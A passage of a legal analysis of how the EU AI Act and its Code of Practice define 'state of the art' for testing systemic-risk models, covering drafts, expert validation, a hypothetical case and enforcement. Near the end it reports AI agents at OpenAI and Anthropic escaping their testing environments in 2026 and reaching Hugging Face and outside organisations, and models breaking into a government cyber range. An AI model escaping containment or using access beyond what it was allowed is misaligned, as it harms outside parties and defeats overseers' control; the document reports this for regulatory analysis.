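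The final version keeps "forefront" but drops practical experience, industry consensus and the role of the AI Office. It moves consensus among providers to the separate definition of best practice and adds "governance" to research and technology. Adding governance makes sense now that frameworks must themselves be state of the art, which the corresponding commitment in the third draft did not require.

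The definition became stricter, but fewer duties used it. The third draft required both safety and security mitigations to be state of the art. Security also had to reach at least the third of five levels on a scale by RAND, an American research organisation. The final Code requires mitigations only to be appropriate, and it describes the outside attacker directly instead of setting a RAND level. It still cites RAND's report as an example of guidance that signatories can compare their measures with.

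The drafts don't explain why the definition changed, and the chairs signed declarations that keep the drafting confidential until July 2030. The change may reflect a trade-off, since providers may have found it easier to accept a demanding standard for tests than for safeguards, because a better test costs money but a stricter safeguard can also make a product less useful. Another possible reason is that industry consensus was too weak a basis for evaluations in a field with so few companies.

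The drafters also gave up some attempts to quantify good testing. The second draft's performance indicators included one that measured elicitation by the engineering hours a company had spent. The third draft removed it because it didn't suit the size and structure of many providers and would not have been sufficient anyway. It also dropped evaluation indicators that companies could game. The phrase "state of the art" avoids these problems but leaves providers less certain how much testing is enough.

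### Does the higher bar fit the Act?

The best textual argument for the Code's definition is that Article 55 omits the words "generally acknowledged", which appear in Article 8 and several other provisions. When legislators use a qualifier in one place and omit it in another, a court will normally ask whether they meant something different. The purpose of Article 55 also supports a higher standard. Systemic risks are by definition specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Tests that the field accepted for last year's models may miss new capabilities in this year's models, so waiting for general acceptance would defeat the purpose of testing.

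Article 55's reference to "standardised" protocols weighs against reading "state of the art" as only the forefront of research. A protocol usually becomes standard after several people have tried it and agreed on how to run it, whereas a method at the forefront may exist only in one laboratory's code. Recital 121 uses nearly the same words as Article 55 when it says harmonised standards are expected to "reflect the state of the art", and those standards are made by consensus. If the phrase means the same in both places, it can't refer only to methods beyond what the field accepts.

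One way to reconcile the texts is to read "standardised" as a requirement to follow a fixed, written procedure, so that others can repeat the test and compare the results. This reading is possible because the Act uses "harmonised standard" when it means the product of a European standards body, and it fits the Code's requirement that evaluations be reproducible. A provider could then use a new method before the rest of the field had adopted it, as long as the provider wrote the method down and applied it consistently.

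Even so, this shows only that Article 55 allows forefront methods, not that the Act always requires them. Omitting "generally acknowledged" removes the need for wide acceptance, but it doesn't add a requirement to go "beyond best practice". The phrase more naturally refers to the middle level of the Kalkar ladder, where an accepted method can still be state of the art if no better method has been proven. The Code's definition goes further, but signatories can choose to accept a stricter standard than the statute imposes.

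The higher bar may also be temporary, since the Code is a stopgap until a harmonised standard exists. That standard would probably contain methods a committee could agree on. Providers could then be held to consensus methods rather than those at the forefront, unless the standard itself required more.

### The Code's legal force

Signing the Code is voluntary. The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, must assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) reports that the Commission published a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025. The Board also confirmed that the Code was adequate. Signatories can therefore use it to demonstrate compliance, but under the Code's objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence. The AI Office could still find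 that a signatory's evaluations fell short of Article 55. A harmonised standard would give stronger protection.

Under Article 56(6), the Commission can go further and give a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act (reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*). The Act doesn't explain what this would mean for a company that has not signed the code.

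The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. Some signatories have no systemic-risk model, so the Safety and Security chapter doesn't currently apply to them. xAI has signed only that chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright obligations.

A provider of a systemic-risk model that hasn't signed the Code has the same duties under Article 55 but must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance to the Commission. It would have to explain its evaluation protocols, how it assesses and reduces risk, how it reports incidents and why its security is adequate. It doesn't have to accept the Code's definition of the state of the art, and could argue that advanced, proven methods satisfy Article 55 even if they don't go beyond best practice. But the Commission has endorsed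 the Code as adequate, so it would probably compare the provider's methods with those of signatories and ask about any that were clearly weaker.

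## Who decides what the state of the art is

Someone has to decide which methods meet the state of the art, whichever definition applies. The third draft of the Code let the AI Office confirm or reject methods in guidance, but the final version dropped that role. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to identify the measures that qualify, how to settle competing claims or when new evidence should change what regulators expect. Legislators chose broad wording on purpose because specific rules on a fast-moving technology can become obsolete before they take effect, as interface, a think tank, explains.

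### Why it is hard to tell

Providers hold much of the evidence. They know how their unreleased models perform, which tests they tried and abandoned, and how customers misuse their products. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, called this "unique knowledge" and gave it as a reason to secure providers' participation in the Code. But providers may also gain from a low standard, so they shouldn't be the only judges of what the state of the art is.

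Some methods lose their value once published. A published technique for getting around a model's safeguards helps attackers as well as testers. If the questions from a test of dangerous knowledge appear online, they can end up in training data, and a later model may repeat the answers without the skill. Providers also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and CCIA asked for the Code to protect trade secrets.

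Experts who see the same evidence may still disagree. AI companies put much of their safety research into interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings, and into monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) questioned both approaches, arguing that detecting a problem doesn't prevent it.

Tests also become outdated quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest range in every completed run, without human help.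 The institute had hardened that network and had not deliberately added a way in. The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

A range that a model always beats still shows that the model is dangerous, but not how much more dangerous its successor is. The hardest range remains useful for weaker models, such as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded on it. A provider that relied on the small network could have been near the forefront of testing in April and well behind by December. The procedure for best available techniques in industrial emissions, with its eight-year revision cycle, would be far too slow to keep up with these changes.

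### What providers do now

One way to find the standard is to look at what leading companies already do. For *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Stelling and colleagues searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages matching the measures in the Code's third draft. The documents included safety frameworks and model cards (reports that companies publish with new models). For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

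Most of the draft therefore had some precedent in the industry. But a passage in a safety framework shows only that a company has described a practice, which it may apply badly or not at all. Stelling and colleagues did not assess legal compliance. Their method is better for identifying best practice, as the Code uses the term, than the state of the art, because research at the forefront may not yet appear in any company's policy.

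Coverage was also uneven. The Code requires signatories to consider four risks by default, namely weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, no company's framework fully covered all four at the time. Anthropic's omitted manipulation, and Meta's omitted loss of control. Companies have since filled some of the gaps. For example, Google DeepMind has added manipulation to its framework.

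The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition of its index. The experts used evidence up to 3 June from public material and companies' survey answers. The grades ranged from B- to F for safety frameworks and from C+ to F for risk assessment. Several companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but some of these lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions.

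The reviewers applied their own standards and weights, so a low grade doesn't establish a breach of the Code. The index is better evidence that the companies differ widely. The reviewers judged even the best of them to be well short of good.

Best practice as the Code defines it can also get worse if companies weaken their safety commitments together, whereas a research finding stays available even if every company stops using it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

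Researchers haven't settled many of the questions either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. It finds a lack of stable scientific consensus, which it attributes to the pace of technological change, and notes that most existing standards on AI risk management predate general-purpose models. It divides the open problems into three types: those where scientists disagree, those where new practices conflict with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it properly.

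These types have different legal consequences. If the only problem is poor implementation, an authority can name an agreed method and ask why a provider isn't using it. If scientists disagree, the Commission's definition for high-risk systems may have no "consolidated findings" to refer to. The Code's definition can still apply, because a field can have a forefront without a consensus, but an authority would have trouble proving where it is. Even widespread practices may not work well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is limited evidence on how effective risk management is in the real world.

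### Expert validation

Eder and colleagues base their proposal on the Code's wording. They argue that because the Code places the state of the art beyond best practice, acceptance by providers can't be the test for it, and a wider community that includes scholars, civil society and independent experts has to validate it. Under their proposal, anyone can propose a method, including a provider, but the evidence for it must be robust. Peer review, independent reproduction or a structured survey of expert judgement could establish that it is.

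A summary by The Future Society (2026), a think tank that worked on the proposal with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sets out three criteria that draw on precedents in EU law:

- **Availability.** Providers must be able to adopt the method with existing technology. Its inventor may disclose only part of it if full publication would create a security risk or make the method less effective.
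- **Proportionality.** The method should offer the best trade-off between effectiveness and burden. When risks are high or uncertain, the precautionary principle justifies more demanding methods even at greater cost.
- **Verifiability.** People other than providers must be able to check the claims. This requires clear documentation and, for experiments, results that others can reproduce.

The procedure would begin with monitoring, to find risks that current measures handle badly or not at all. Companies, academics and others would then develop better measures, send their evidence to the AI Office and, where appropriate, share it more widely. The AI Office would assess whether a measure meets the criteria and announce any change to the state of the art. It could ask the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise it under the Act, about difficult claims.

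Eder and colleagues recommend that the AI Office publish guidance on how to judge a measure's effectiveness and create secure channels for submitting evidence. The panel would formally give opinions on disputed claims, and the Office would regularly consult leading researchers, government AI safety institutes and networks of evaluators. The Office would also keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. This would restore the role the AI Office had in the third draft, but with outside experts in place of industry consensus.

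### Certainty, cost and secrecy

A register would improve legal certainty, because companies could look up which methods the AI Office accepts. The Code gives providers too little guidance on how to turn its requirements into a working system, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). A register would also reduce the circularity that Fraser and Bello y Villarino complained of, because companies and a standards committee would no longer be waiting for each other to define good practice.

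If the AI Office kept a register of state-of-the-art methods and added a better test two weeks before a company released a model, the company would need to know whether to test the model again. A fixed transition period would settle this, but it would let companies knowingly use an inferior test until the period ended. Companies might also stop looking for methods better than those listed. The register would not bind the courts, which could decide that a listed method goes further than Article 55 requires.

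The burden of compliance was one of the main complaints about the Code's drafts. Two papers in the German parliament's lobbying register illustrate the objections. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* criticised provisions that were too complex, went beyond the Act or assumed expertise that the field did not yet have. It warned that these provisions would use up limited risk-management resources without clear benefit. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* asked for measures that focus more on outcomes and less on methods. Both papers came before the proposal by Eder and colleagues, so neither responds to it.

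An outcome-based rule works better for safeguards than for tests, because a test's result doesn't show what the test missed. The complaint about resources is more persuasive, because skilled testers are scarce and each new method takes time away from others. Proportionality addresses this only if someone can estimate both the benefit and the burden. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) announces a paper on this problem that staff of the AI Office and the Commission's research service helped write in a personal capacity.

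Secrecy is harder to accommodate. Every provider with the duty would need access to the restricted part of the register, so a company that submits its best technique would be handing it to its rivals. Some companies might keep such techniques to themselves. Others might submit an expensive test they already pay for, so that their competitors have to pay for it too. The AI Office would have to watch for submissions that raise rivals' costs more than they improve safety.

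The procedure would also need staff and expertise. In June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 experts to the Scientific Panel for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel's tasks already include advising on evaluation methods, but the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* shows that on 23 November it was still working out the scope of its initial work on evaluations and the main risks. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. According to an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and the EU should build the capacity to check them.

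Eder and colleagues make a good case that providers alone should not decide what the state of the art is. The AI Office probably can't yet maintain a current register of every relevant method. It could more easily maintain a short list of tests for the most serious risks, with each entry expiring on a set date unless the Office renews it.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, researchers publish a new elicitation method for tests of hacking ability in January, and an independent team reproduces their results in March. By April, one of the six providers of systemic-risk models uses the method, which raises measured success on a set of 100 tasks from 20% to 45% and adds ten days of testing. Another provider tests its new model in April with the old method and reports a 20% success rate. With the new method, this model would also have scored 45%.

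The new method is probably not yet state of the art under the Commission's definition for high-risk systems, which Gipiškis and colleagues quote. The reproduction in March is a step towards a consolidated finding, but use by one provider in six is weak evidence that the field accepts the method as good practice. That definition doesn't govern systemic-risk models, but if a court read Article 55 in the same way, the provider could defend a test that missed 25 of the 45 tasks its model could do.

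The Code leads to a different result. The method isn't best practice yet, unless the other five providers already accept it as the best but haven't adopted it. But it does look like the forefront of research, at least since March, and Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation that is at least state of the art. The provider would therefore have to use this method or one that works as well. It could not rely on the exception for simpler tests that conclusively rule out a risk, because a result of 20% is not conclusive when a published method would have produced 45%.

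The duty to match the skills of likely attackers also matters here, because capable attackers can use the method once it is public. In scenarios with such attackers, the provider may have needed to use the method since January, even if no one had yet reproduced the results.

The method also meets two of the criteria that Eder and colleagues propose. It's available, because researchers have published it and a provider uses it. It's verifiable, because another team has reproduced the results, though the evidence would be stronger if that team had used a different model. Whether it's proportionate depends on what the extra ten days could change. If the provider's safety framework required stronger safeguards once a model succeeded on 40% of the tasks, and only the new test would trigger them, ten days would seem reasonable. If the provider already applied its strongest safeguards, the new test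 would add much less.

If the AI Office took six months to assess the method, it might not add the method to the register until the autumn, long after the provider's tests in April. The provider could still be in breach, because the Code doesn't make the duty depend on an announcement. But if experts had disagreed about the method in the meantime, the provider would have a fair argument for a lower fine, or none.

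### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) adds that a company could also face a ban. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert from the Scientific Panel can also lead the Commission to demand information, and panel experts may carry out evaluations.

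The AI Office has begun to say who it considers fit to test models. In July it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. In its view, evaluators should know the field they are testing and be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, describes these as current views that may change as the field develops. These views help identify a competent evaluator but don't establish which test is state of the art.

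The first major enforcement cases under the EU's AI rules concern incidents from the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

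The Scientific Panel contributed some of the questions. They covered every case in which a model had escaped containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

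As of 6 December 2026, no published Commission decision or court judgment had interpreted "state of the art" as the AI Act uses it. These cases may not produce an interpretation either. The Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during internal testing. Even if the Act covers them, the Commission could rely on the duties to assess risks and to provide adequate security, which Article 55 imposes without mentioning the state of the art. The Commission would need to interpret the phrase if it alleged that the companies' evaluations were too weak to reveal what their agents could do.
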